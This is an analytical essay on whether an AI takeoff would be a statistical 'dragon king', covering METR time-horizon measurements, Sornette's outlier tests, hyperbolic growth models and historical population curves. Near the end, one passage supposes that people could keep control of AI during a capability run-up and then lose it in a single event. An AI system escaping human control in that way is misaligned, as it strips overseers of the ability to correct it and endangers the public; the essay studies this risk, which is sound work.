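One of Christiano's predictions from 2021 can now be checked. OpenAI had recently introduced Codex, a model that writes code, which Christiano thought was not yet useful. He predicted a series of slightly better coding assistants that would speed up programming very significantly before any takeoff ended. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it improved dramatically within two years and programmers adopted it everywhere. Steady improvement is only modest evidence for Christiano's view, because Yudkowsky's view allowed for a wide range of outcomes.

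Coding systems improved step by step. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures each system's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the system completes about half the time. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the horizon for software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. It reached about five hours with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that many developers were by then running AI agents on several tasks at once, which made it harder to measure the time they saved on each.

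Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon. On three measures, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then progressed two to three times as fast as ordinary models. This resembles the pattern Grace found in older technologies. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the shape of the acceleration remains uncertain. The fourth measure showed no acceleration.

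Christiano had also expected AI to double the speed of the whole field of AI research at some point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined one company, which redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimate for all developers was 1.4 times, so the field had probably not reached Christiano's milestone.

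Progress also looks different on work that computers can't mark automatically. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

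In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures for real work inside AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark extrapolations predicted.

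## What makes an extreme event a dragon king?

For a given measure of size, Sornette defines a dragon king by two criteria. The statistical criterion is that the event lies beyond the distribution of smaller events of the same kind. The mechanistic criterion, which Sornette and Ouillon (2012) treat as central in *Dragon-kings*, is that the event grew through an amplifying mechanism that was not fully active in the smaller ones. The mechanism may still have been present all along at low strength.

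### Does one criterion suffice?

An event can be an outlier and still fail the second criterion. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (Wheatley and Sornette, 2015) examines falls within single trading days on 11 American and European share indices from 2005 to 2011. On five European indices, the largest outlier coincided with the London bombings of 7 July 2005. On three American ones, it coincided with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Wheatley and Sornette attribute the European outliers to a shock from outside the market and the American ones to an instability within it, when trades were mostly triggering further trades. They conclude that only some of their outliers are dragon kings.

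The literature is inconsistent about whether events caused by outside shocks count as dragon kings. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (Li, Sornette and colleagues, 2024) says the term was coined to stress that such events originate inside the system. But its list of possible mechanisms begins with outside shocks, such as the meteorite that struck the Earth 66 million years ago.

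Hurricanes work differently from ordinary clusters of clouds, since they draw heat from the warm sea and can sustain themselves for weeks. Yet no hurricane stands above the power law for rainfall. The sizes of rainfall events follow that law up to a point, beyond which events are rarer than it predicts because the atmosphere can hold only so much water. When researchers separated hurricanes from other rain, they found that hurricanes made the largest events much more likely. Sornette and Ouillon therefore accept hurricanes as "hidden" dragon kings. A search for isolated points above a power law would have missed their effect.

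Sornette has since used the term more loosely. In *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory* (2026), he calls the 2026 crisis in the Strait of Hormuz a "global dragon-king" because tightly linked energy, finance and trade systems amplified a regional conflict. He does not test statistically whether it differs from smaller crises. Without such a test, it is hard to tell a dragon king from any large event with an interesting history. A convincing case needs evidence for both criteria, although the statistical evidence can take more than one form.

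Neither criterion involves speed. Sornette and Ouillon describe simulations in which one kind of dragon king was an abrupt shock and another was a steady drift that lasted far longer than any other. Sornette also argues that most crises arise while some underlying condition changes smoothly, with no large push from outside. So a takeoff could be a dragon king even without a jump.

### Bak's rival view

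The physicist Per Bak thought that extreme events usually need no special mechanism. His theory of self-organised criticality is easiest to picture with a sandpile. As grains fall on it one at a time, the pile steepens until it is always close to sliding. The next grain may then move a few others or start an avalanche across the whole pile. Avalanche sizes follow a power law, and the grain that starts a huge avalanche is no different from any other. On this view, a great earthquake is a small one that kept growing. The same idea connects power laws with Taleb's black swans.

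Sornette and Ouillon call the view dangerous because nobody can be held responsible for catastrophes that are pure surprises. That may be a reason to hope Bak was wrong, but it isn't evidence against his view.

An experiment on rats provides better evidence. Sornette reports that researchers gave nine rats a fairly low dose of a drug that causes seizures by strengthening the coupling between neurons. The energies of their seizures followed a power law, as Bak would expect. Another 19 rats received the highest dose they could tolerate, and their seizures also followed a power law over much of the range, but there were too many very large seizures to fit it. Both views can therefore be right, depending on how strongly the parts of a system are coupled. The experiment is persuasive because the researchers changed the suspected mechanism and saw the distribution change, whereas most explanations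 of outliers come after the event.

### Rupture, crashes and citations

Sornette's clearest physical example is the breaking of a composite material. Under a constant load, small cracks form, each giving off a burst of sound. The energies of these acoustic emissions follow a power law that stays much the same throughout the sample's life. Then one crack grows uncontrollably and the sample breaks, releasing many times more energy than any earlier crack did.

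Sornette's graph marks the final rupture only with an arrow, and he mentions the audible snap. But Sornette and Ouillon cite later experiments on rock in which the final rupture was much larger than the power law for the earlier emissions predicted. Researchers also understand the mechanism fairly well. Small cracks join up, and beyond a certain size a crack is hard to stop. Researchers can break as many samples as they like, so the case doesn't depend on a single unusual event.

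Financial crashes are harder to classify. Sornette studies drawdowns, which are runs of losses from a price peak to the next low. He argues that using daily figures obscures the worst events by splitting them into pieces. The Nasdaq index falls by 10 per cent in a day about once in 1,000 trading days, or once every four years. If each day's fall were independent of the last, the chance of three such falls in a row would be (1/1,000)³, or one in a billion, which means about once in 4 million years. Yet markets around the world have had many crashes of this size in recent decades.

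This calculation shows that large losses are not independent of one another, but showing that crashes are outliers requires comparing them with other drawdowns. Sornette and Anders Johansen made that comparison and found that one curve, with a tail slightly fatter than an exponential, fitted about 99 per cent of drawdowns. At the 99.9 per cent confidence level, they rejected the hypothesis that the rest belonged to the same distribution. Two-thirds of the outliers they identified were stock market crashes that followed large bubbles.

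When Janczura and Weron fitted a curve to only the largest drawdowns, roughly the top tenth, none stood out from it, but when they fitted it to all drawdowns, most of the top tenth did. Sornette and Ouillon take this as proof of two regimes with different mechanisms. There may well be two regimes, but one that includes a tenth of all drawdowns is much less exceptional than a handful of great crashes.

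The third case shows how slowly a dragon king can grow. Golosovsky and Solomon (2012), in *Runaway Events Dominate the Heavy Tail of Citation Distributions*, counted the citations that 418,438 physics papers from the 1980s had received by July 2008, an average of 24 each. A power law fitted the counts up to about 1,000 citations, but all 190 papers above that level had more citations than it predicted, and the excess grew with the citation count. Sornette and Ouillon place the start of the dragon-king range at about 1,500 citations.

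To find out why, Golosovsky and Solomon followed individual papers from 1984. They picked out 89 that had received 30 or 31 citations by the end of 1986. By 2008, the least cited of these had 40 citations and the most cited had 2,254. Most papers stopped gathering citations after about 15 years, but a few were still gaining them just as fast after 25 years.

The physicists then measured how well a paper's citations in one year, relative to papers of the same age and citation total, predicted its citations in the next. The correlation was weak for moderately cited papers but above 0.9 for papers with more than 1,000 citations, so the growth of those highly cited papers was almost deterministic. Simulations that included these correlations produced a group of runaway papers much like the real one, while simulations without them produced a power law and no runaways.

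This is strong evidence for both criteria, although the correlation may arise simply because some papers are more useful than others year after year. The correlation also rose steadily with the number of citations, so the mechanism strengthened gradually rather than switching on at a threshold.

Golosovsky and Solomon also considered hyperbolic growth as an explanation. They found that a paper's citation rate rose slightly faster than in proportion to its total citations, which corresponds to a feedback exponent b of 0.2 to 0.28. But the rate also fell sharply as papers aged, and they judged this feedback too slow to produce the runaways. A positive exponent is not enough to produce a runaway if the constant k in the growth equation shrinks quickly.

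### From positive feedback to a singularity

In a material under load, by contrast, feedback can lead all the way to a blow-up date. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar with cross-section S that carries a constant load F. The stress in the bar is F/S, and it damages the material at a rate that depends on a positive exponent n:

dS/dt = −(F/S)^n

As the bar gets thinner, the stress rises, which makes the bar thin faster. The cross-section S shrinks in proportion to (t* − t)^(1/(n+1)), so at t* it reaches zero and the stress becomes infinite.

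With n = 1 and 100 days until t*, the stress rises by only 41 per cent in the first 50 days. It has doubled by day 75, and by day 99 it is ten times its starting value. The resemblance to a hyperbolic takeoff is exact. If σ is the stress, the equation becomes

dσ/dt = σ^(n+2)/F,

which is the growth equation for A with b = n + 1 and k = 1/F.

A real bar breaks before the stress becomes infinite. Li and colleagues call the extreme event that occurs instead of the singularity a dragon king. The run-up is the accelerating phase, and the terminal event is the rupture, crash or change of regime that ends it. In the composite material, the cracks during the run-up follow a power law, and only the final rupture lies beyond it.

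Markets follow a similar pattern in Sornette's account. During a bubble, rising prices attract buyers, who push prices up faster than exponentially. During the crash, falling prices cause more sales. The drawdown measures the crash, so the dragon king is the crash, not the bubble that made it possible. This leaves open whether the last part of a growth curve could itself be a dragon king.

Some proposed dragon kings don't involve a singularity. The large seizures in rats came from neurons firing together, and the growth of Paris had no blow-up date.

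### How the tests work

A large gap between the biggest event and the second biggest may look like proof of a separate mechanism, but power laws produce such gaps by themselves. Suppose the second-largest event in a sample has size x. The largest is then a random draw from the part of the tail above x. The chance that it exceeds x by a factor of at least R is

(Rx)^(−μ)/x^(−μ) = R^(−μ).

The largest event is therefore at least ten times as large as the second largest in 10 per cent of samples when μ = 1, in 1 per cent when μ = 2, and in 22 per cent when μ = 2/3, which fits the energies of earthquakes. These percentages don't depend on the number of events in the sample.

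*Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions* (Pisarenko and Sornette, 2011) introduces two tests that allow for such gaps. The first, the DK-test, ranks the events from largest to smallest and takes the logarithm of each size. Under a power law with exponent μ, the gap between the k-th logarithm and the next averages 1/(μk), so the gaps tend to be widest among the largest events. Multiplying each gap by its rank k makes them comparable. The researcher then divides the average adjusted gap among the suspected dragon kings by the average among the other events.

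The exponent μ cancels out of this ratio, so the researcher doesn't need to estimate it. The researcher uses the ratio to calculate a p-value, the chance of a ratio at least this high if every event followed the same power law. Suppose μ = 1 and the largest event is 20 times the second. The top gap is ln 20, or about 3, and the other adjusted gaps average about 1. In a large sample, a ratio of 3 has a p-value of 5 per cent, the same answer as 20^(−1).

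The second test, the U-test, does require an estimate of μ. The researcher fits a power law without the suspected events and then calculates how likely an event of each rank would be to reach its observed size. In both tests, Pisarenko and Sornette count a p-value below 0.10 as evidence of a dragon king. They applied the tests to cities and to agglomerations, which include suburbs:

| Suspected dragon king | Population counted | Lowest U-test p-value in the top ten ranks | Dragon king by the DK-test? |
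|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | City | 0.12 | No |
| Paris | Agglomeration | 0.145 | Yes |
| London | City | 0.098 | Yes |
| London | Agglomeration | 0.52 | No |
| Moscow and St Petersburg | City | 0.21 | Yes, both |

Whether a city qualifies as a dragon king can depend on where its boundary is drawn. Paris passes only the DK-test, and only if its suburbs are included, while London passes only if its suburbs are excluded. The result can also depend on which smaller cities a researcher includes in the comparison. New York is not an outlier among the 39 largest American agglomerations, but New York, Los Angeles and Chicago together pass the DK-test when compared with the next few agglomerations. Pisarenko and Sornette suggest that it may be worth defining a dragon king relative to a stated number of smaller events.

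The threshold of 0.10 is also lenient. A single test at that level would flag about one in ten samples that contain no dragon king, and Pisarenko and Sornette applied two tests to the cities of 13 countries, so London's p-value of 0.098 is weak evidence on its own.

Wheatley and Sornette later identified more serious weaknesses. Two outliers of similar size can hide each other because the gap between them is small, which is called masking. For example, the 15 largest releases of radiation from nuclear plants include a cluster of four: Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym. The DK-test gave a p-value of 0.13 for these four, while a model that allowed for a separate cluster gave 0.01. The opposite error, swamping, occurs when one enormous outlier makes the ordinary events tested with it look like outliers too.

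Both tests also assume a particular distribution for the smaller events. Wheatley and Sornette simulated samples of 30 events that had no outliers but came from a distribution with a fatter tail than the tests assumed. In one case, the tests they compared raised false alarms 30 to 50 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 10 per cent. A standard check of the assumed distribution missed the error about half the time. A low p-value may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong distribution for the smaller events.

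### Disputed earthquakes and floods

Since the 1980s, some seismologists have argued that certain faults produce "characteristic" earthquakes, which rupture a whole fault or segment and are similar in size each time. These would be dragon kings if they occurred more often than the power law for the fault's smaller earthquakes predicts.

One proposed example is the 2004 earthquake at Parkfield, California. Extrapolation from smaller earthquakes in the area gave a largest expected magnitude of 5.65, but the actual magnitude was 5.95. Sornette and Ouillon point out that the earthquake released only about twice the predicted energy. A factor of two is unremarkable, because the gap formula with μ = 2/3 implies that the largest event in a sample is at least twice the second largest in 63 per cent of cases.

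The choice of area also affects the result. Researchers who drew a boundary around a single large fault reported more large earthquakes than the power law predicts. Others replied that the excess disappeared when they removed the boundary. Forecasts based on the characteristic earthquake hypothesis have also done badly, and Li and colleagues conclude that it could be called unsupported.

They nevertheless think that large earthquakes may have a mechanism of their own. In computer simulations, some ruptures stop by themselves and reach a magnitude of at most about 6 to 6.5, while others keep spreading until they meet a strong barrier. Earthquakes thus have a plausible amplifying mechanism but no agreed outliers, the reverse of the market falls on the day of the London bombings.

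Sornette and Ouillon also repeat a warning from the seismologists Main and Naylor about illusory dragon kings. Anyone who searches many regions for a large gap will find some by chance, and a test has to allow for that search. Even a gap that appears regularly may have an ordinary explanation. The largest aftershock of an earthquake is typically about 1.2 magnitudes smaller than the main shock, so it releases roughly a sixtieth of the energy. Sornette and a colleague, Agnès Helmstetter, reproduced this gap without a separate mechanism for the main shock, by combining the usual power law with the rule for how many aftershocks an earthquake of a given size triggers.

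The dispute about floods involves a different mistake, which is combining floods from records of different lengths. A standard curve fitted all but the largest of the Colorado River's yearly floods recorded from 1921 to 1962. Sachs and colleagues added two even larger floods, one from 1884 and one from more than a thousand years ago. They argued that a power law fitted all three, so none was a dragon king. Sornette and Ouillon thought the data looked more like two populations of floods, but they doubted that conclusion too, because the two older floods were the largest from a much longer period.

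If floods follow a power law with exponent μ, the size of the largest flood in N years grows in proportion to N^(1/μ). With μ = 2, the largest flood in 1,400 years would typically be almost six times the largest in 42 years. If researchers include that flood with 42 years of ordinary floods, it will look like an outlier even if the same mechanism produced them all. Sornette and Ouillon conceded that the largest flood in the 42-year record might be a dragon king, but only a rigorous test of that single event could show whether it was.

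## Is the end of a hyperbolic curve an outlier in its own history?

Every statistical test for dragon kings compares a suspected event with a population of smaller ones. The closest thing a takeoff has to such a population is the earlier part of the same curve. On a hyperbola, growth in the final year is many times faster than it was decades before, but it is an outlier only if it is too fast to fit the distribution that the earlier growth rates follow. The growth equation implies that it does fit.

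### The distribution of growth rates

The growth rate on a hyperbola, g = 1/(b(t* − t)), is above some level x whenever less than 1/(bx) years remain before the blow-up date. Suppose someone records it at regular intervals over the last T years before t*. The share of records above x is

(1/(bx))/T = 1/(bTx).

This is a power-law tail with μ = 1, much like that of French cities, whatever the value of b.

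With b = 0.5 and T = 100 years, growth starts at 2 per cent a year. It exceeds 10 per cent for the last 20 years, 100 per cent for the last 2 years, and 1,000 per cent for the last 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. These periods make up 20, 2 and 0.2 per cent of the century. On a graph of these shares against growth rate, with logarithmic scales on both axes, the final ten weeks lie on the same straight line as the rest of the century.

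*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the general rule that if x = y^(−γ) and y can come arbitrarily close to zero, x has a power-law tail with μ = 1/γ. Here y is the time left. The growth rate has γ = 1, so μ = 1. Capability is proportional to (t* − t)^(−1/b), so its tail has μ = b. In the example b = 0.5, which makes the tail of capability heavier than that of the growth rate. If someone samples capability at random moments, the highest value is at least ten times the second highest in 10^(−0.5), or 32 per cent, of cases.

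One might object that this derives one power law from another, but the paper replies that the first is a fixed relationship between two quantities, while the second is a statistical distribution. That is fair, but for a takeoff it means that the straight line only restates the hyperbola and adds no evidence about what causes the growth, so it wouldn't support Bak's theory of self-organised criticality. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) recommends considering simple explanations of this kind before elaborate ones.

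In *Sweeping of an instability*, Sornette (1994) argued that many supposed examples of self-organised criticality had a different cause. Some condition drifts slowly towards the point where the whole system becomes unstable, and fluctuations grow as that point approaches. Researchers who pool the fluctuations from the entire approach get a power law, even though the system is on its way to breaking. He discussed acoustic emissions, earthquake foreshocks and even real sandpiles in this light.

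### Testing the final year

Suppose growth is measured once a year, with the last three measurements taken 3, 2 and 1 years before the blow-up date. With b = 0.5, the measured growth rates are 67, 100 and 200 per cent a year. The highest rate is only twice the second highest. In half of all samples from a power law with μ = 1, the highest value is at least twice the second highest.

Applying the DK-test to the last 30 yearly rates gives the same result. The adjusted gap between the two highest rates is 0.73 times the average of the other adjusted gaps, which gives a p-value of 0.49. The final rate would have to be almost ten times the one before it to bring the p-value below 0.10, the threshold that Pisarenko and Sornette use.

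The timing of the measurements could produce a larger gap. If the last measurement comes five weeks before the blow-up date, the rate is about 11 times the previous year's. When yearly measurements fall at random relative to that date, the highest rate is at least ten times the second highest in one case out of nine. The power law predicts one in ten, so a gap this large still needs no special explanation.

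The test ignores the order of the measurements. It assumes independent draws, but on a hyperbola every rate is higher than the last. Thirty independent draws would come out in rising order about once in 10^32 attempts, so the perfect ordering is evidence of a trend. The p-value of 0.49 is therefore not a true probability, and it means only that the final rate doesn't stand out in size.

Uneven records can create false outliers. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) uses only four population figures for the years 0 to 1500, and much denser data for recent times. Suppose someone records growth in the example yearly for 99 years and monthly in the last year. Rates of 200 per cent or more make up 11 per cent of the records, although growth is that fast for only 1 per cent of the time. On a graph, the excess would look like a group of dragon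 kings. This is similar to the mistake of combining floods from records of different lengths.

The real process also has to leave the hyperbola before t*, so it never reaches the highest rates. In Johansen and Sornette's data, population growth peaked in 1970, about 80 years before the predicted singularity, and so missed roughly the last 4 per cent of the curve. A takeoff that left the example curve at the same relative point would never grow faster than 50 per cent a year. If anything, a hyperbola that meets a limit ends with too few extreme growth rates, a shortage that Pisarenko and Sornette call a "negative dragon king".

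A sudden takeoff would look different. Suppose growth varies from year to year but averages about 3 per cent, and then leaps to 30 per cent. If ordinary years follow a steep power law that starts at 2.5 per cent and has μ = 5, the best of 30 years is typically about 5 per cent. Thirty per cent is six times that, and the chance of a gap that large is 6^(−5), or about 1 in 7,800. On the hyperbola, growth also reaches 30 per cent, but it was already 26 per cent the year before.

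If growth stays at 30 per cent for five years, some tests could miss even this outlier, because the five high values mask one another. Wheatley and Sornette simulated samples of 50 events, each with a tight cluster of five outliers. A test that started with the largest event and worked downwards detected outliers in 4 per cent of the samples, while a model that allowed for a separate cluster detected them in 95 per cent.

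### Other comparison populations

The same hyperbola may still be an outlier when compared with other technologies. In the example, capability is 2,500 times its starting level when two years remain. A technology that kept improving at the initial 2 per cent a year would by then be at only seven times its starting level. If most technologies improved like that, the takeoff would be an extreme outlier among them, even though no single year is an outlier within the takeoff's own history.

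In work summarised by Sornette and Ouillon, Ancey describes extraordinary snow avalanches that travel much further than earlier ones because they fill gaps in the ground, knock down forests or switch to a new course. Such an avalanche may be a dragon king on its own path. But few avalanches follow any one path, so researchers pool data from a whole mountain range, where the sizes may follow a plain power law. The reverse could be true of a takeoff, which could be unremarkable in its own history but an outlier in data pooled from many histories.

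Whether the largest insurance claims from catastrophes between 1990 and 2004 were outliers depends on how the curve is fitted. Janczura and Weron found no outliers when they fitted a curve to only the largest claims, which included those from Hurricane Andrew and the attack on the World Trade Center. When they fitted a power law to all the claims, the two largest were outliers.

Like some past disasters, a takeoff could be appalling without being an outlier. The eruption of Toba about 73,000 years ago threw out 2,800 cubic kilometres of material, nearly 19 times as much as Tambora did in 1815. Sornette and Ouillon report that both eruptions fit the power law for smaller ones.

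Wars have an even heavier tail. Sornette gives an exponent of about 0.4 for their intensity. If deaths followed a power law with that exponent, the worst event in a sample would be at least 100 times as deadly as the second worst in 16 per cent of samples. An AI disaster that killed 100 times as many people as the deadliest war would therefore not count as an outlier at the 0.10 threshold. Deaths cannot exceed the number of people alive, so the power law must fail somewhere, but the test doesn't include that limit.

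The choice among these populations depends on the question being asked. Comparing the takeoff with its own past is most useful for extending a trend, because it tests whether the trend continues. Comparing it with other technologies is more relevant to finding out how often anything like a takeoff happens.

### One takeoff and a handful of eras

Few events outside a takeoff's own history are comparable to it. The closest are Hanson's three past accelerations, which came with humans, farming and industry. Suppose each made the economy grow exactly a hundred times faster. The takeoff then adds a fifth growth rate to the four earlier ones.

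If the takeoff also speeds up growth a hundredfold, the DK-test gives a p-value of 0.73 when the power law starts at the lowest of the five rates. If it speeds up growth a millionfold, the p-value is still 0.42. Growth would have to become about 10^21 times faster for the p-value to fall below 0.10. The p-values are this high because the past steps are so large and so few that a power law fitted to them allows a next step of almost any size.

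This problem is milder in more ordinary samples. Wheatley and Sornette put a single moderate outlier into samples of 15 events, and their best tests detected it only 30 per cent of the time. The same tests raised a false alarm in about 10 per cent of samples without an outlier. With 50 events and a much larger outlier, the best detection rate was 69 per cent.

The result for London, one of the clearer ones in the research on cities, also depends on having enough other gaps for comparison. London passed the DK-test only when Pisarenko and Sornette included at least five of the gaps further down the ranking.

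In their citation study, Golosovsky and Solomon found that a power law and a log-normal distribution fitted sets of about 1,000 papers equally well. The runaway papers became visible as a separate tail only in sets of more than 10,000. AI Impacts examined just 38 technological trends in its study of discontinuities. A sample of that size might reveal a huge outlier, but it would reveal little about the shape of the tail.

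A high p-value for a takeoff among a handful of eras is therefore very weak evidence that the takeoff belongs with them. Checking whether the growth rates stay on the line 1/g = b(t* − t) would be more informative, because it uses the whole curve and the order of the data. But if a single hyperbola described the whole of a continuous takeoff, the takeoff would pass this check by assumption. It could fail only if the exponent or the pace changed along the way.

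### The run-up and the terminal event

So far the suspected dragon king has been a period of fast growth. In much of Sornette's work, the dragon king is instead the event that follows and ends the growth. Sornette and Ouillon describe the fall in the oil price from July 2008 as a dragon king that followed an accelerating bubble. Hong Kong's main share index also repeatedly accelerated and then crashed. It grew by an average of 13.8 per cent a year over three decades, but Sornette points out that it never settled at that pace. After eight of its peaks, it lost more than 15 per cent in less than three weeks.

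Treating a takeoff this way requires specifying its terminal event and the smaller events of the same kind. The terminal event could be a catastrophe caused by AI, which could be compared with earlier AI accidents by deaths or financial losses. It could also be the moment when growth meets a physical limit, and its size would then be the fall in the growth rate. The equation for capability contains none of these quantities.

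The equation also doesn't imply that the end will be violent. Sornette stresses that his method predicts when a bubble will end but not whether there will be a crash, since the price may level off or decline slowly. Johansen and Sornette interpret the singularity in world population as a change of regime. They think the slowdown since 1970, which has not been a collapse, may mean the change has already begun.

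A terminal event doesn't have to be a disaster either. Sornette and Ouillon list childbirth as a plausible dragon king. In the weeks before birth, the muscles of the uterus contract irregularly. As the muscle fibres become more strongly coupled, they begin to contract together, and labour starts once the coupling passes a critical value.

In the citation case, by contrast, the run-up itself is the outlier, and no collapse has to follow. Golosovsky and Solomon expect even the runaway papers to eventually be cited less often, once their results are so well known that nobody needs to cite them. But they will keep the citations they already have.

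The distinction isn't entirely clear in finance either. Sornette reports outliers among both the runs of gains and the runs of losses in the shares of 30 large American companies. The runs of gains were unbroken rises, though, not bubbles that built up over months or years. Sornette and Ouillon also describe population models in which the extreme event is a boom together with the crash that follows it.

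AI capability growth seems closer to the citation case. A bubble can burst because its price depends on buyers expecting further rises, whereas an AI system that has learned to do research doesn't lose the ability when investors become pessimistic. A takeoff could slow down without undoing what it had produced. By this analogy, the takeoff as a whole would be the candidate dragon king, and it would have to be compared with other technologies, which are too few for a good test.

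The harm from a takeoff could still follow the pattern of a crash. People might keep control of AI throughout the run-up and then lose it in a single event much larger than any earlier failure. Someone who studied only the growth of AI capability could miss this dragon king, because every point in their data could still fall on the line.

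## Has one law of accelerating growth held all along?

Population and economic output may have followed one hyperbola for thousands of years, in which case explosive growth this century would continue a curve much older than AI. Several researchers have fitted such a curve to historical data. The main difficulties are that figures for the ancient world are very poor and that growth stopped accelerating about 60 years ago.

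### The doomsday formula

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. Biologists often assume that a population grows more slowly as it becomes crowded, because its members compete for food. Von Foerster's group argued that a human population's growth rate may instead rise with its size, because people can communicate and so cooperate against nature almost as if they were a single player.

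They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s and fitted the formula

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the population and t is the year. This is the growth equation with b of about 1.01. The growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population, and each doubling takes about half the time left. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7 per cent.

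The blow-up date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

That day has now passed. For 1 July 2026, the formula gives a population of about 475 billion, growing at 265 per cent a year. The United Nations projection for the same date, as reported in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), is 8.30 billion, growing at 0.83 per cent a year. With the blow-up date moved 5.5 years later and nothing else changed, the formula still gives about 31 billion for July 2026.

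But the formula worked well for three decades after its publication. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby of George Washington University published a follow-up, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy only around 1993. After that, the gap between its predictions and the actual population widened quickly. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that the formula implied population would be doubling every five years by 2016.

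The population's growth rate fell below the formula's well before the population itself did. In the 1960s, population grew by 2.0 per cent a year, against 1.6 per cent in the formula. In the 1970s both rates were about 1.9 per cent, and in the 1980s actual growth was 1.8 per cent, against 2.4 in the formula. The total stayed above the formula until the 1990s because it was already ahead when growth fell behind, so checking only the total would have revealed the break more than a decade late.

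### From people to ideas to more people

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) gives an economic explanation for the curve, based on two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that population rises until people consume all the food their technology can produce. The second is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something. A larger population therefore produces more inventions, and each costs the same to make however many people use it, so technology improves faster.

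Let Z be the level of technology and P the population. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the last, and total output is Z × P^α with α below one. Income per person is then Z × P^(α−1). If population always adjusts to keep income at subsistence level, P is proportional to Z^(1/(1−α)).

The exponent 1 − α is the share of output that goes to landowners. Kremer considers one-third a generous estimate. With that share, population rises as the cube of technology, so doubling technology supports eight times as many people.

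The second assumption makes the growth rate of technology equal to cP, where c is the research productivity of one person. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so its growth rate is

cP/(1−α).

This is proportional to P, so b = 1, almost exactly the value von Foerster's group had found by fitting a curve.

Growth can stay hyperbolic even if ideas get harder to find. Kremer also considers a case in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. With the same land share, b falls to two-thirds, which still makes growth hyperbolic. The feedback would disappear only if each doubling of technology made percentage progress eight times harder, cancelling the eightfold increase in population.

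The loop operates across the whole area where ideas can spread. Kremer points out that Belgium's small population doesn't keep it from being rich, because it can use technology invented elsewhere. But societies with no contact had to rely on their own inventors, and Kremer found that those with larger initial populations had faster growth in both technology and population. This is useful evidence for the mechanism because it doesn't depend on history following any particular curve.

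If b is 1 and the pace is constant, the growth rate divided by the population should be the same in every period. The figures below come from Kremer's table, apart from the UN projection for 2026.

| Period beginning | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Percentage points of growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.07% | 9.9 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 2.8 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.3 |
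| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.6 |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% | 0.5 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.6 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.5 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02% | 0.7 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81% | 0.4 |
| 2026 | 8,301 | 0.83% | 0.1 |

Between 1700 and 1960, population rose fivefold and the last column hardly changed, apart from a dip to 0.3 in the period after 1850. This is strong support for a single law over those 260 years.

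The earlier rows fit badly. Population was growing by 0.14 per cent a year in 1000 BC, and it didn't grow faster than that until after AD 1000, when there were five times as many people. Von Foerster's formula also gives 95 million people for AD 1, far below the 170 million in Kremer's table. So the close fit his group reported depends partly on which estimates of ancient population they used.

### One curve with random shocks

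A smooth curve may be too strict a standard for a history that includes the Black Death and two world wars. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), published by Open Philanthropy, therefore uses a model in which growth tends to accelerate as the economy gets larger, but random shocks can delay or hasten the acceleration for centuries.

Roodman modelled world output instead of population because he considered output a better guide to a society's capacity to innovate. His series starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people living on the equivalent of $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total. It ends in 2019 with about $74 trillion.

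The model can produce very different histories from the same starting point. In one of 20 simulations, output exploded by 3000 BC, while in others it still had not by AD 5000. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of a larger set of 10,000 simulations. When Roodman restarted the model from 2019, the median blow-up year was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way.

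He had hoped that randomness would make an explosion possible rather than inevitable. But in the fitted model, the chance that output never explodes after 2019 is 1 in 10^69. The model contains nothing that could permanently stop the acceleration, so this number is not a forecast for the real economy.

Roodman's trend line reaches $500 trillion ten years before the blow-up date and $30.7 quadrillion one year before it, which implies an exponent b of about 0.56, well below the exponent of 1 for population. The longer period is probably part of the reason, because population grew faster in the last few millennia BC than an exponent of 1 would produce.

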